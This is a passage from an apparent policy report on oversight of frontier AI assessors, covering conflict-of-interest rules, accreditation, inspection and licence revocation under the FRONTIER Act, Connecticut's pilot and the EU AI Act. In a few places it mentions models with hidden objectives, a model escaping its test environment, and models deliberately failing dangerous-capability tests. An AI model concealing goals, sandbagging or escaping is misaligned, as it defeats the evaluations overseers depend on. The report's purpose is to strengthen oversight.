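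On average, advisers without a conflict suggested about $16 per jar, those with a hidden conflict about $20, and those with a disclosed conflict about $24. Guessers discounted the advice more when they knew about the conflict, but this offset only part of the extra exaggeration. With disclosure, guessers earned less and advisers earned more. The researchers thought advisers exaggerated further because they expected the discount, and perhaps also because they felt less guilty once the guessers had been warned.

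Unlike these advisers, AI assessors have a reputation to protect, expert readers can check some of their work, and they can avoid some conflicts. Sah and Loewenstein found in 2014 that when advisers could choose whether to have a conflict, the prospect of disclosing it led more of them to refuse it. A register should therefore work best for ties that an assessor can give up, such as shares or a consulting contract. It is less useful for ties the assessor can't do without, such as access to the developer's models. It could even do harm if disclosing in a report that the developer supplied free computing power makes everyone feel that they have dealt with the problem.

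California's AB 1405, enacted in September 2026, will require AI auditors to register with the state by 2029, which would give an inspector a list of people to check. The register's entries could still be incomplete, because an assessor can satisfy a vague disclosure rule with a vague statement. Readers need to know the amount and date of each payment and what share of the assessor's income it represents.

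### Reports that reach the regulator and the developer together

If the developer receives the report first, it can ask for changes or withhold it. Section 5(f) of the FRONTIER Act would require an IVO to submit each assessment report to the developer and the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security at the same time. The developer would then have 14 days to tell the IVO what it will fix, and the IVO would have another seven days to say whether that is enough. The developer could dispute the findings but couldn't prevent the government from seeing the original version. If the IVO later decided that a favorable finding no longer held, it would have to tell the developer and the Under Secretary within seven days.

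Timestamps make the rule easy to check, but its text doesn't stop an IVO from showing the developer a draft or describing a finding over the phone beforehand. The developer could still get the report softened before anyone submits it.

Developers who review drafts can correct factual errors and spot trade secrets. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, lets developers mark confidential information in its reports before publication but does not let them remove unfavorable findings. A regulator could keep these benefits by requiring the IVO to send each draft to the regulator and the developer at the same time.

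The FRONTIER Act would also require the IVO's lead partner to sign a declaration with every report. The partner would certify that the report is accurate and omits nothing material, that the IVO was qualified and free from conflicts of interest, and that the assessment followed the regulations. Brundage and colleagues cite evidence from financial auditing that signatures by lead auditors improved results. Signing makes the lead partner, who is the most tempted to be lenient, bear some of the risk of leniency, but it does little about unconscious bias.

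### What the AI proposals require

The FRONTIER Act's clearest conflict-of-interest bans apply to the annual compliance audit in Section 4(c), its lighter form of checking. A developer would need this audit if, over the past three years, it had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. The developer couldn't hire an auditor if either had a financial interest in the other. It could pay the auditor, but neither the payment nor its amount could depend on the results. The auditor's report would have to list the people involved and any conflicts they have.

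These bans don't extend to the more demanding IVO assessment, which applies to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period. Section 3(c) leaves the rules for IVOs to the Under Secretary, who would have 180 days after enactment to issue them. The regulations must cover conflicts of interest and require IVOs to report their funding sources. Applicants would also have to demonstrate "independence from the artificial intelligence industry", and an IVO that lost its independence could lose its license.

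Simultaneous submission applies only to IVO assessments. A compliance auditor gives its report to the developer, which has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy and to send the redacted copy to the government. If the developer redacts anything, it must also send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy. This makes the final report difficult to hide, but the developer still receives it first.

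| | FRONTIER Act: compliance audit | FRONTIER Act: IVO assessment | Brundage and colleagues | AEF-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | No financial interest in either direction | Left to regulation | No direct equity for lead auditors; others disclose theirs | Recusal of people with direct equity in their own or their immediate family's hands |
| Pay that depends on results | Banned | Left to regulation | Banned | Banned |
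| Dependence on one client | No limit on fees | Left to regulation | Avoid material dependence | Disclose financial dependence |
| Disclosure of conflicts | In the audit report | Funding reports to the government and a signed declaration | Public disclosure, possibly through a register | Disclose potential conflicts |

Brundage and colleagues propose the broadest rules, including cooling-off periods and restrictions on consulting, but their proposals are not binding. Members of the AI Evaluator Forum have adopted AEF-1 voluntarily. SecureBio, for example, discloses in every public report whether a developer funded the work. The FRONTIER Act would have legal force, but much of its strength depends on regulations that have not been written.

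Other governments have left similar gaps. Illinois will require annual audits of large frontier developers from 2028 by auditors who are "financially independent" of them. California enacted a later version of SB 813 in September 2026, under which the state will approve IVOs that show independence, among other things. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to help its AI Office work out what independence should require of outside evaluators.

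Leaving the details to regulators makes sense in a market this new, and they can revise a fee limit faster than a legislature can. But a basic ban on result-based pay doesn't need technical study, and Congress could extend the ban in section 4(c) to IVOs.

### Four test cases

METR, an AI assessor, accepts free tokens from developers and uses them for research and engineering as well as evaluations. A ban on ownership doesn't cover this, and a ban on result-based pay covers it only if the developer ties the supply to the findings. AEF-1 would require the assessor to disclose any resulting financial dependence. A fee limit could help if it counted tokens at their market price. For example, a nonprofit with $20 million in cash income and $4 million in free tokens from one developer would get about 17% of its resources from that developer, just above the accountants' threshold.

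The tokens an assessor needs to test the developer's own model are a form of access, and charging the assessor for them could make the testing worse. A contract could guarantee them for the whole assessment, whatever the assessor finds. Tokens for the assessor's other research are closer to a gift, so the assessor should pay for those or get them from someone else.

**A lead auditor who recently left the developer** may still own its shares, may have helped design the controls under review, and may want to go back someday. The equity rules in AEF-1 and in Brundage and colleagues' proposal would deal with the shares but not the other two problems. The FRONTIER Act's ban on financial interests might not cover even the shares, because it refers to the interests of "the third party" without saying whether that includes the audit firm's employees.

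Brundage and colleagues suggest that recent employees could work as subcontractors on a narrow technical task instead of leading the audit. They acknowledge that a subcontractor could do the real work while someone else leads in name only, and see signed findings as a partial remedy. The FRONTIER Act could block this compromise for IVO assessments, because it would hold subcontractors to the same conflict-of-interest requirements as the IVO. To allow it, the regulations would need to set different requirements for leaders and specialists. In either role, a former employee shouldn't judge work done while they were at the company.

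If a nonprofit assessor's donor holds shares in the developer but nobody at the nonprofit does, ordinary ownership bans have no effect. The donor's influence depends on how much the nonprofit would lose if the donor left. A donor who gives 2% of its budget has little influence, while one who gives half could force it to close. The simplest solution is to treat a donation from a significant shareholder like a fee from the developer, subject to the same limit.

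To enforce this, a supervisor would need to know who owns the developer. The FRONTIER Act would require large, privately held developers to identify everyone who owns at least 5% of the company, or did within the past five years. That would cover the largest investors, but even a 1% stake in a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars is worth billions. A donor can also give through a foundation or another grantmaker, so the nonprofit would need to ask where the money originally came from.

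A donor's shares in one AI developer can also bias a nonprofit assessor against that developer's rivals, since a harsh report on a rival could make the donor richer. A rule that covers only ties to the assessed company would miss this conflict. The FRONTIER Act's broader phrase, independence from the AI industry, could cover it, but a strict reading might rule out most of the donors who now support AI assessment.

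Scale AI, a large supplier of training data to AI developers, announced an agreement in early 2025 to evaluate models for the US AI Safety Institute. Developers could test their models with Scale and choose whether to share the results with the institute. A few months later, Meta bought a 49% stake in Scale. A ban on financial interests in either direction between assessor and developer would clearly cover that stake if Scale assessed Meta's models.

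Without such a stake, the case depends on whether a supply contract counts as a "financial interest", which the FRONTIER Act doesn't define. A ban modeled on Sarbanes-Oxley would bar the firm from assessing its data customers, because it would be testing behavior that its own data had helped produce. The firm might also learn which tests a model would face and sell data that prepares the model for them. This is the easiest of the four cases. The firm shouldn't assess its data customers, and there is a good argument for barring it from assessing their rivals too, since it probably wants to sell data to them.

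### Would strict rules exclude the experts?

Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialized nonprofits and government institutes probably have only a few hundred full-time employees working on frontier AI safety evaluations. Many other experts work for the developers, used to work for them or own their shares. A rule that excluded all of them might leave developers with assessors who were independent but couldn't recognize a serious problem.

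This drawback is real, but its size varies greatly between rules. Simultaneous reporting and bans on result-based pay don't disqualify anyone. A consulting ban makes firms choose between two lines of business, but their staff can still do the work. Ownership bans and cooling-off periods exclude people, though often only from certain jobs or for a limited time. A 15% fee limit is the most likely to shut out a whole specialist firm, so it makes sense to start with a higher limit and lower it as the market grows.

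People excluded from a decision can still share what they know. A former employee can explain how the developer's training system works and suggest where to look for weaknesses, while someone else decides what to test and writes the conclusions. For compliance audits, accountants and security testers already have many of the necessary skills, and few of them have worked for a frontier developer.

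Conflict-of-interest rules do little about friendships and shared views. Kalkar and colleagues cite researchers who describe "cultural or social entanglement" between evaluators and developers' employees, in which the two groups often have the same friends and similar ideas about which risks matter. An assessor who has sold every share and waited out a long cooling-off period could still find a former colleague's argument unusually convincing. Adding people from other fields to the team would help more than another financial rule.

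Some exceptions will be necessary while the field is small. Brundage and colleagues would require assessors to justify any departure from the usual safeguards and disclose it prominently. Exceptions should also expire, because an assessor that can renew one indefinitely has little reason to train or recruit someone without the conflict.

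## Granting accreditation and inspecting assessors

Conflict-of-interest rules do little unless somebody checks that assessors follow them. An accreditor can examine an assessor's staff, finances and methods before the assessor starts work, and later inspect its completed assessments. The American bills on AI cover the initial examination much more fully than later inspection, although experience in older industries suggests that inspection matters more.

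### What an applicant has to show

Suppose a research group of 30 people wants to assess frontier models. Under the FRONTIER Act, a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, the group would send a plan to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The plan would describe the benchmarks, metrics and methods the group would use, and how it would keep them current as models change. It would also explain how the group would prescribe corrective action, name any subcontractors and give the technical qualifications of the people doing the work.

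Before granting a license, the Under Secretary would have to find that the group is independent of the AI industry and that "every element" of its plan is adequate to ensure that the models it assesses achieve acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation. No applicant could meet the second requirement if it were read literally, because an assessor can only recommend fixes and the developer decides whether to make them. The Under Secretary would presumably accept a plan that is good enough to detect problems.

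The bill also defines "acceptable" to mean that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A group that is excellent at testing for biological weapons risks may not know how to estimate those benefits. Panels of experts on particular risks could advise the Under Secretary on who should get a license. This should help, since few officials will understand both virology and cyberattacks.

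In Connecticut's pilot, applicants would write much of the standard themselves. The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) describes the bill as amended in April. An applicant would choose which risks to evaluate and, for each one, propose a definition of the acceptable level, a way to measure it, a target, and a protocol for checking that verified models keep meeting the target. It would also submit its governance structure, conflict-of-interest policy, and staff qualifications. The state's consumer protection commissioner would then sign a memorandum with each approved assessor specifying which harms its verification covers.

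This draws on applicants' expertise, but an assessor that defines "acceptable" loosely will attract developers more easily. The commissioner would have to notice the loose definition, and a consumer protection department probably has few people who can judge a benchmark for cyberattacks.

The international standards focus more on procedure. Under ISO/IEC 17011, an accreditation body reads the applicant's documents, visits its offices and usually watches its auditors at work on a client's premises. People who took no part in this review then decide whether to grant accreditation, and the certificate states what the applicant may assess. The accreditation body must return at least every two years and repeat the full review within five.

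A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, came out in 2025 and covers firms that certify AI management systems under ISO/IEC 42001. It specifies what their auditors need to know and how to calculate how long an audit should take. Meeting the standard shows that a firm can check whether a developer assigns responsibility for risks and follows its own procedures, but not that the firm could tell whether a model would help someone build a weapon.

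Under the EU's AI Act, national authorities designate private assessors called "notified bodies". An applicant must be independent of the companies it assesses and their competitors, and must have enough expert staff of its own to judge any work it contracts out. The European Commission and other member states then have two weeks to object if the applicant is accredited, or two months if it relies on other evidence.

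These designation rules have applied since August 2025. The duties that notified bodies will check were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest, or August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. Notified bodies will examine only some high-risk systems, including certain biometric ones. The Act deals with general-purpose models separately, so notified bodies won't assess frontier models as such.

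| | Who approves the assessor | What sets its scope | Checks after approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | The bill's list of catastrophic risks and the assessor's plan | Extra assessments on demand, and access to reports and supporting files |
| Connecticut pilot | Consumer protection commissioner | A memorandum with each assessor | An annual report to the attorney general |
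| ISO/IEC 17011 | An accreditation body | The accreditation certificate | A visit at least every two years and a full review within five |
| EU AI Act | A national authority | The types of AI system in the designation | Monitoring by the national authority |

Limiting accreditation to specific kinds of tests lets a young field get started. An accreditor could approve a research group for cybersecurity tests now and for biological ones once the group has hired the right people. Brundage and colleagues propose something like this, with tiers of accreditation and endorsements for specialties. But customers tend to see the word "accredited" and not look up what it covers.

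### A designated assessor that never tested the product

An entry examination shows an assessor's ability, but a capable assessor can still do very little work. This happened with the assessor of Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French breast implant manufacturer.

PIP needed a notified body's approval to sell its implants in Europe. It chose and paid TÜV Rheinland, a large German testing company officially designated for this work. TÜV Rheinland reviewed the design file and audited PIP's quality system. Between 1998 and 2008 it visited the company eight times, always with advance notice. It never examined PIP's business records or had the implants tested.

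For most of that time, PIP filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved gel, and its staff hid the evidence before each visit. French government inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010, after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures. By then, roughly 300,000 women worldwide had PIP implants. A French court convicted the company's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, of fraud in 2013.

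PIP deceived TÜV Rheinland too. The EU's Court of Justice later held that, under the law at the time, notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records unless they had evidence that something was wrong. But a German patient who sued argued that PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have exposed the fraud, which seems plausible, because an implant maker has to buy its gel from someone. An AI auditor would make a similar mistake if it read a developer's safety framework and interviewed its staff but never opened the logs of the tests the staff said they had run.

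The EU responded by examining its assessors much more strictly. From 2013, experts from the Commission and other countries joined national authorities in reviewing notified bodies for medical devices, and the Commission recommended unannounced visits to manufacturers. The number of notified bodies fell from about 80 before the scandal to fewer than 60 by 2017. A new regulation that year made every body apply again, and only about 20 had qualified when it took effect in May 2021. By 2025 the number had risen to around 50.

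Some of the bodies that disappeared were presumably the weak ones the EU wanted to remove. Others were still waiting for reviews, which took a long time. The shortage was so bad that in 2023 the EU gave manufacturers of older devices until 2027 or 2028 to obtain new certificates, so many products stayed on sale under the approvals that the reform was meant to replace.

### How to inspect an assessor

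In the strictness condition, inspection raises d, the chance that someone detects leniency. In the earlier example, a 10% chance of detection meant that the accreditor had to revoke the license in at least 80% of the cases it discovered. If inspectors reviewed every report and recognized leniency half the time, the accreditor would need to revoke the license in only 16% of discovered cases. Few regulators could review every report, but frontier AI is a tiny market. Even if all six of the accord's signatories needed an IVO under the FRONTIER Act, the minimum would be 12 regular reports a year.

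The cheapest way to inspect an assessor is to re-examine a finished assessment. An inspector reads the working files and checks whether the evidence supports the conclusion. The FRONTIER Act would make this possible by requiring IVOs to keep their supporting materials for at least five years and show them to the government on request. However, the inspector sees only what the assessor chose to record.

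Repeating the tests reveals more but is more expensive. The developer has to preserve the exact version of the model, and an honest repeat can still produce a different answer if the result depends on how the assessor counts cheating, as with METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol. The bill would let the Under Secretary order extra assessments to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings. It doesn't require a different IVO to do them, but it should, because an assessor has an obvious reason to confirm its own work.

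An accreditor can also plant a flaw and see whether the assessor finds it. In 2012, journalists from the BMJ and the Daily Telegraph invented a metal hip implant with the same defects as real ones that manufacturers had withdrawn. They took the paperwork to notified bodies around Europe and found one that was prepared to approve the implant.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded, but the fourth, which could only send the model prompts, did not. An accreditor that used such an exercise to test assessors would need to give them all the same access, or the results would reflect their access instead of their skill.

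A test with one planted flaw reveals little about an assessor's skill. Suppose a good assessor finds 80% of planted flaws and a weak one finds 50%. If the accreditor plants ten and fails anyone who finds five or fewer, it will wrongly fail the good assessor about 3% of the time but fail the weak one only about 62% of the time. Making ten convincing flaws would also take a lot of work and a developer's cooperation.

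Testing laboratories have long compared their results on identical samples. AI assessors could do the same by evaluating the same models. An assessor that regularly rated models safer than the others did would deserve closer inspection, though its ratings might be the correct ones. The assessors could also agree and all be wrong if they use the same public benchmarks.

Assessors may behave better during any inspection they know about. Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017) found a sign of this in American hospitals, whose accreditor makes unannounced visits that last about a week. Among patients who entered hospital during those weeks, 7.03% died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% in the weeks before and after. The difference is small, but it suggests that staff took more care while inspectors were there. Watching an auditor at work, as accreditation bodies do, probably has the same limitation.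 Reading old files avoids it, because the auditor couldn't have known which ones an inspector would choose.

### How the US inspects financial auditors

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created after the Enron fraud, runs the best-known inspection program for private assessors. According to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year*, the board inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller ones every three years. Inspectors review a selection of audits, mostly risky ones plus some chosen at random.

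PCAOB inspectors' most serious finding about an individual audit is a "Part I.A" deficiency, which means the firm signed its opinion without enough evidence to support it. The company's accounts may still have been correct, just as an AI assessor can reach the right verdict about a model after hardly testing it. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) also notes that inspection findings aren't meant to be a comprehensive assessment of a firm, though the center represents audit firms and has an interest in playing the findings down.

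A firm sees a draft of its inspection report and has 30 days to contest it. It can then ask the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the board, to review the findings before publication. Criticisms of a firm's quality controls stay confidential for a year, and the board publishes them only if the firm hasn't fixed the problem by then, as it did with one firm in March (PCAOB, 2026). This gives firms a strong reason to fix problems, although their clients may not know about them during that year.

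Among the Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC), the share of inspected audits with a Part I.A deficiency rose from 12% in 2020 to 26% in 2022 and 2023. It fell to 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. Thomson Reuters' *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* gives the 2025 rates for the next two firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, as 34% and 33%. Inspectors found faults in 66% of the brokerage audits they examined that year, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

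These rates depend on how strict both the inspectors and the auditors are. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) argues that the latest fall is suspicious. EY's rate dropped from 28% to 5% in one year, and the post estimates a 1 in 14,000 chance that the Big Four's overall improvement was due to luck. The board also finished the four reports up to nine weeks apart, whereas a year earlier all four had the same date. The post suggests that some firms may have persuaded the board or the SEC to remove findings that the inspectors had proposed, but admits that this is speculation.

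The 2025 figure looks less strange in the longer record, since the rate was only 12% in 2020. Tougher inspectors could explain part of the rise after that, in which case some of the recent fall may be a return to normal. Bramwell (2026), in *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says*, reports that the board's staff found continued improvement across a broad range of firms in 2025. The high rates at BDO and Grant Thornton also show that inspectors weren't lenient with every firm, but this doesn't rule out the post's suspicion that they favored the firms with the most political influence.

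Outsiders can't settle the question, because the law keeps the drafts and the firms' objections secret. An AI accreditor could avoid this problem by publishing how many findings it dropped between draft and final report. It could also inspect a random sample each year using fixed criteria, which would make the yearly rates easier to compare.

### The inspector's own position

Suspicion about the results has grown partly because the PCAOB has been under attack. It is a private nonprofit corporation, not a government agency (TXCPA, *Saved by the Byrd Rule*, 2025). In 2025, House Republicans tried to use a large budget bill to abolish it and move its work into the SEC. The Senate parliamentarian ruled that the proposal would need 60 votes (Flook, *PCAOB Elimination Plan Flies Into ‘Byrd Rule’ Wall in Senate*), and the Senate dropped it.

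The PCAOB keeps all its legal powers, but an accountant is challenging its funding, appointments and disciplinary system in court. The Trump administration's Justice Department defended the board in December 2025. In June 2026 an appeals court ruled only that the accountant couldn't sue under a pseudonym (King & Spalding, *Auditor Liability Bulletin*, 2026).

The SEC has replaced all but one of the board's members. It also cut the board's 2026 budget by 9.4%, to $362 million, according to NYSSCPA's *SEC Cuts PCAOB Funding by 9.4%*. Enforcement slowed sharply after the previous chair left in July 2025. Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity* counts 28 completed actions over audits that year before she left and five afterward.

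In June 2026 the PCAOB's new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, outlined plans to revamp its inspection program, Cohn (2026) reports in *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections*. The board also proposed dropping a rule that would have made the largest firms hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality controls, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*.

Brundage and colleagues want policymakers to create a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" for AI, similar to the PCAOB, with standards that the government approves. Such a body can hire and adapt more freely than a government agency. But the PCAOB lost people, money and much of its enforcement activity within about a year, even though its statute remained in place, so separate legal status offers limited protection from a government that wants lighter oversight.

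### Whether inspection improves audits

Some of the best evidence on inspections comes from foreign audit firms with clients on American stock exchanges. The PCAOB must inspect these firms, but for years some countries, including China, wouldn't let its inspectors in. Lamoreaux (2016) compared auditors in those countries with auditors in countries that allowed inspections. Auditors who could expect an inspection warned more often that a client might fail, reported more weaknesses in clients' internal controls and gave clients less room to adjust their reported profits. The two groups hadn't differed in this way before inspections began.

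The auditors didn't choose their group, which removes much of the selection problem found in other studies of assessors. But the countries differed in other ways, and a warning isn't always correct, since an auditor who fears inspectors might issue too many.

The PCAOB began inspecting different American audit firms at different times, which Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2020) used to study the effect of inspections. After a firm's inspections began, share prices reacted more strongly to its clients' earnings announcements. Investors apparently trusted the reported earnings more, but this is only indirect evidence about the audits.

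Inspection also drives out weak firms. DeFond and Lennox (2011) found that more than 600 small auditors stopped auditing listed companies after the 2002 reforms. These firms had worse records than those that stayed, and their former clients were more likely to receive a warning from the next auditor. Most seem to have left because they didn't want inspectors to read their files, rather than because of the entry requirement, since they had been free to register with the new board.

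The studies support inspecting AI assessors but don't show how much inspection is enough. Accounting inspectors also have a big advantage in their profession's detailed standards for what counts as sufficient evidence. Until AI assessment has comparable standards, inspectors will find it easier to show that an assessor skipped a test than that it chose a poor one.

### Lenient accreditors

An accreditor funded by fees from the bodies it approves has a serious conflict of interest when one body pays a large share of those fees. The Office of Thrift Supervision, a US bank regulator, funded itself with fees from the savings banks it supervised. Between 2003 and 2008, Washington Mutual alone provided 12% to 15% of its revenue. Countrywide, a big mortgage lender, switched to the office from another regulator in 2007. Washington Mutual failed in 2008, and Congress later abolished the office.

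The PCAOB avoids this problem because audit firms don't fund it, but the SEC's control of its budget makes it depend on the government instead. An AI accreditor funded by a levy on developers would be in the same position, but a levy fixed for several years at a time would be harder for a hostile administration to cut.

Supervisors can also be lenient when no fee depends on it. Agarwal and colleagues (2014) studied American banks that federal and state regulators took turns examining on a fixed schedule, so the banks couldn't choose the easier examiner. Federal regulators lowered a bank's safety rating about twice as often as state regulators did. The researchers attributed the states' leniency mainly to concern for the local economy and partly to having fewer resources. They found no sign that officials were hoping for jobs at the banks. A state that wants AI companies to stay might well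 be lenient with their assessors too.

Assessors could apply wherever approval is easiest. Connecticut's evaluation of its pilot must recommend legislation for reciprocity with other states, where that would be advantageous. Reciprocity would save assessors from applying in each state, but if every state accepts the others' approvals, the most lenient state sets the standard for all. Connecticut could limit this problem by accepting approvals only from states that inspect completed assessments.

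In the United States, several private accreditation bodies compete for the same applicants. The EU tries to prevent such competition. Each member country has one national accreditation body, which may not seek a profit or compete with its counterparts abroad, and an assessor must normally apply to the body in its own country. But these rules don't stop a manufacturer from choosing an assessor in another country, as PIP did.

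An accreditor that doesn't understand the work will tend to check paperwork because that is what it can judge. Good inspectors are hard to find even in accounting. Cooley's *The Coming SEC-PCAOB Merger* lists arguments against abolishing the PCAOB, including that its inspectors are experienced auditors in high demand who probably wouldn't accept government pay. An AI accreditor would find hiring harder, since AI experts can earn far more from developers than accountants can from audit firms. It could borrow specialists from universities or national laboratories for a few weeks at a time, provided they have no ties to the assessor or the developer.

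### The dispute over licensing

Some of the demand for licensing comes from assessors. In the commentary *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, November 2026), a working auditor calls for rules on the White House accord, partly to protect careful auditors "from being undercut by those who don't" do the work properly. Established firms also gain when a license keeps new rivals out, but the argument is sound because a careful assessment takes longer and costs more, and a buyer who only needs a certificate has no reason to pay the difference.

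In October 2026, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would not require evaluators to have a license. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as converging on independent verification, which is true only in a broad sense. A developer can support outside assessment, as OpenAI does, without agreeing that the government should decide who performs it. Fathom acknowledges that the harder question is what verification should look like.

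The strongest practical objection to licensing is the shortage of qualified people. Europe's medical-device reform ran into this problem when it combined a strict entry process with a limited supply of them. The FRONTIER Act allows for the shortage by starting developers' duty to hire an IVO one year after the first license goes to an organization with room for a client. But slow licensing would then delay the whole system. If the Under Secretary rejected every applicant, or never decided, no developer would ever have to hire an IVO.

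The tests may also be too immature for a licensing authority to judge. Brundage and colleagues divide AI audits into four levels of assurance and think the top two aren't yet technically feasible. A license based on today's methods could lock them in, because an IVO that seriously departs from its approved plan would risk losing its license. The bill requires each plan to explain how its methods will keep up with the technology, but whether that is enough depends on how quickly the Under Secretary approves changes, since frontier developers release new models every few months.

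Under the bill, only the IVO that judges whether a developer's safeguards are adequate would need a license. The third party that performs a compliance audit would need "demonstrated competence" but no government approval. The entry examination would therefore cover the assessors whose mistakes would do the most harm, but examiners have the fewest agreed standards for judging them. Compliance auditors' work would be the easiest to check, yet the bill provides for no routine inspection of it.

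However, an accreditor has nothing to revoke if an assessor has no license or other accreditation. Anthropic's approach might work for an assessor like METR, whose donors expect independence, but it does nothing to restrain a less scrupulous firm that a developer hires for being easy to please.

A provisional license would resolve most of these objections. The accreditor could admit assessors quickly after checking their ownership, staff and basic methods, restrict them to the risks they know how to test, and inspect every report they produce in the first year. A weak assessor would get a license more easily than under the FRONTIER Act but would find it much harder to keep. The accreditor would need inspectors from the first day, so Congress would have to fund them before the first assessor applied.

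## Withdrawing accreditation

A provisional license disciplines an assessor only if the accreditor is willing to revoke it. Under the strictness condition, the risk that inspectors could discover skipped tests or a softened report deters an assessor only if it would probably lose its license as a result. Regulators in other industries have often decided that revocation would do more harm than good.

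### From complaint to appeal

Suppose an IVO passes a frontier model, which later breaks out of its test environment. A former employee then tells the accreditor that the IVO never ran the containment tests described in its report. This tip triggers a revocation case. A bad inspection or a client's complaint could also trigger one.

The accreditor then investigates. It reads the IVO's files, interviews the people who signed the report and decides whether the IVO may keep working in the meantime. If the tip was accurate, the accreditor formally finds that the facts meet a legal ground for revocation. The IVO can contest this finding at a hearing before the accreditor decides on a sanction, and can usually appeal to a court or a higher agency. If it loses, its clients need a new assessor, and somebody has to decide how far to trust its old reports.

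The FRONTIER Act, which is before the U.S. House of Representatives, details the grounds for revocation but leaves most of the other steps unspecified. Expert panels would advise the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security on revocations, but the bill gives IVOs no hearing or appeal of their own. By contrast, a developer whose model the Commerce Secretary suspended in an emergency could demand a hearing and get a decision within 30 days, and the Secretary would have to show adequate evidence for the order.

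An IVO would have to rely on general administrative law. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a federal agency must normally give a license holder written notice and a chance to fix the problem before revoking the license. The agency can skip these steps if the misconduct was willful or if public safety or the public interest requires faster action. Courts can also overturn arbitrary decisions.

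The Under Secretary would also need investigators, but the bill provides no money for them. It lets the Under Secretary charge developers a fee, but only to cover the cost of registering them. A LessWrong post about the bill is aptly titled *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*.

Connecticut's law sets out even less procedure. Section 47 of the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026) lets the consumer protection commissioner suspend or revoke an IVO's approval "in the commissioner's discretion" and doesn't mention a hearing. State law requires notice before an agency revokes a license, but a court might not count approval for a voluntary pilot as a license.

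Hearings protect strict IVOs as well as lenient ones. A developer with political influence could respond to a harsh report by complaining about the IVO that wrote it, and an official who wanted to help the developer could probably find a technical breach to use as grounds for withdrawing accreditation. Without a hearing, outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the withdrawal was justified.

A long appeal can keep a bad assessor in business. When the PCAOB disciplines an audit firm, an appeal to the SEC automatically suspends the penalty, and the proceedings are normally secret until they end. One small firm, Gately & Associates, issued 29 more audit reports on public companies while it contested its case. An AI accreditor could avoid this by barring an assessor from signing new reports during an appeal, as long as a judge reviewed the restriction within a few weeks.

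### Grounds for revocation

An assessor can lose its license for its conduct, for losing its independence, for using outdated methods, or because a model it approved turned out to be unsafe. The FRONTIER Act, Connecticut's law and the EU's AI Act treat these grounds differently.

| | FRONTIER Act | Connecticut | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct | A misleading plan, a serious departure from the plan, or a breach of an IVO's statutory duties | An ineffective or misleading process, or a breach of the pilot's conditions | Failure to fulfill its obligations |
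| Independence | A material change that compromises independence from the AI industry | The IVO is not an independent third party | Failure to meet the independence requirements |
| Methods | Technology has made its methods obsolete | An ineffective process | Failure to meet the competence requirements |
| Outcomes | Verified models failed to achieve acceptable risk mitigation, subject to a defense | A verified model caused the relevant harm or risk because of a material deficiency in the IVO's program | No separate ground |
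| Other | Regulations could add grounds | Continued participation is against the public interest | None |
| Sanction | The Under Secretary must revoke | The commissioner may suspend or revoke | The authority must restrict, suspend or withdraw, depending on seriousness |

Conduct is the easiest ground to prove, because an inspector can compare an assessor's promises with its files. The law can still make it difficult by requiring proof of intent. The PCAOB can revoke a firm's registration only for intentional, knowing or reckless conduct, or for repeated negligence. That might never cover an auditor who sincerely reads the evidence in a client's favor. The FRONTIER Act doesn't require intent for any of its six grounds, so it could cover this kind of leniency.

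But the bill is too harsh on small mistakes. One of its six grounds for revoking a license is that the IVO "has failed to comply with its obligations" under section 5, which include giving an opinion within seven days on how a developer plans to fix its problems. Read literally, this ground would strip an IVO of its license for giving that opinion a day late. The bill requires a departure from the IVO's plan to be serious, and Congress could apply the same condition here.

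Loss of independence requires a quick response, but not necessarily a punishment. If a developer buys a large stake in an IVO, the IVO should immediately stop assessing that developer and its rivals, even if everyone has behaved honestly. The IVO might regain its license by undoing the deal. Suspension therefore suits this case better than revocation, but revocation is the only response the FRONTIER Act lists.

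An assessor can also lose its license for outdated methods without having done anything wrong. If models learned to recognize the standard tests for dangerous abilities and deliberately fail them, the methods of every IVO that relied on those tests would become obsolete at about the same time. The Under Secretary would then have to revoke all their licenses just when the government most needed help from people who understood the problem. It would be more sensible to set a deadline for replacing the tests and ban the use of the old ones in the meantime.

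A duty to revoke is stricter on paper than Connecticut's discretion to do so, but it still leaves the official discretion earlier in the process, where outsiders can't see it. King, who supports the FRONTIER Act, describes losing a license as a "stark binary incentive" for IVOs to do rigorous work. But the Under Secretary has to revoke only after making one of the six findings, and an official who thinks revocation would be a disaster can avoid making one. The investigation might drag on or end in a private agreement.

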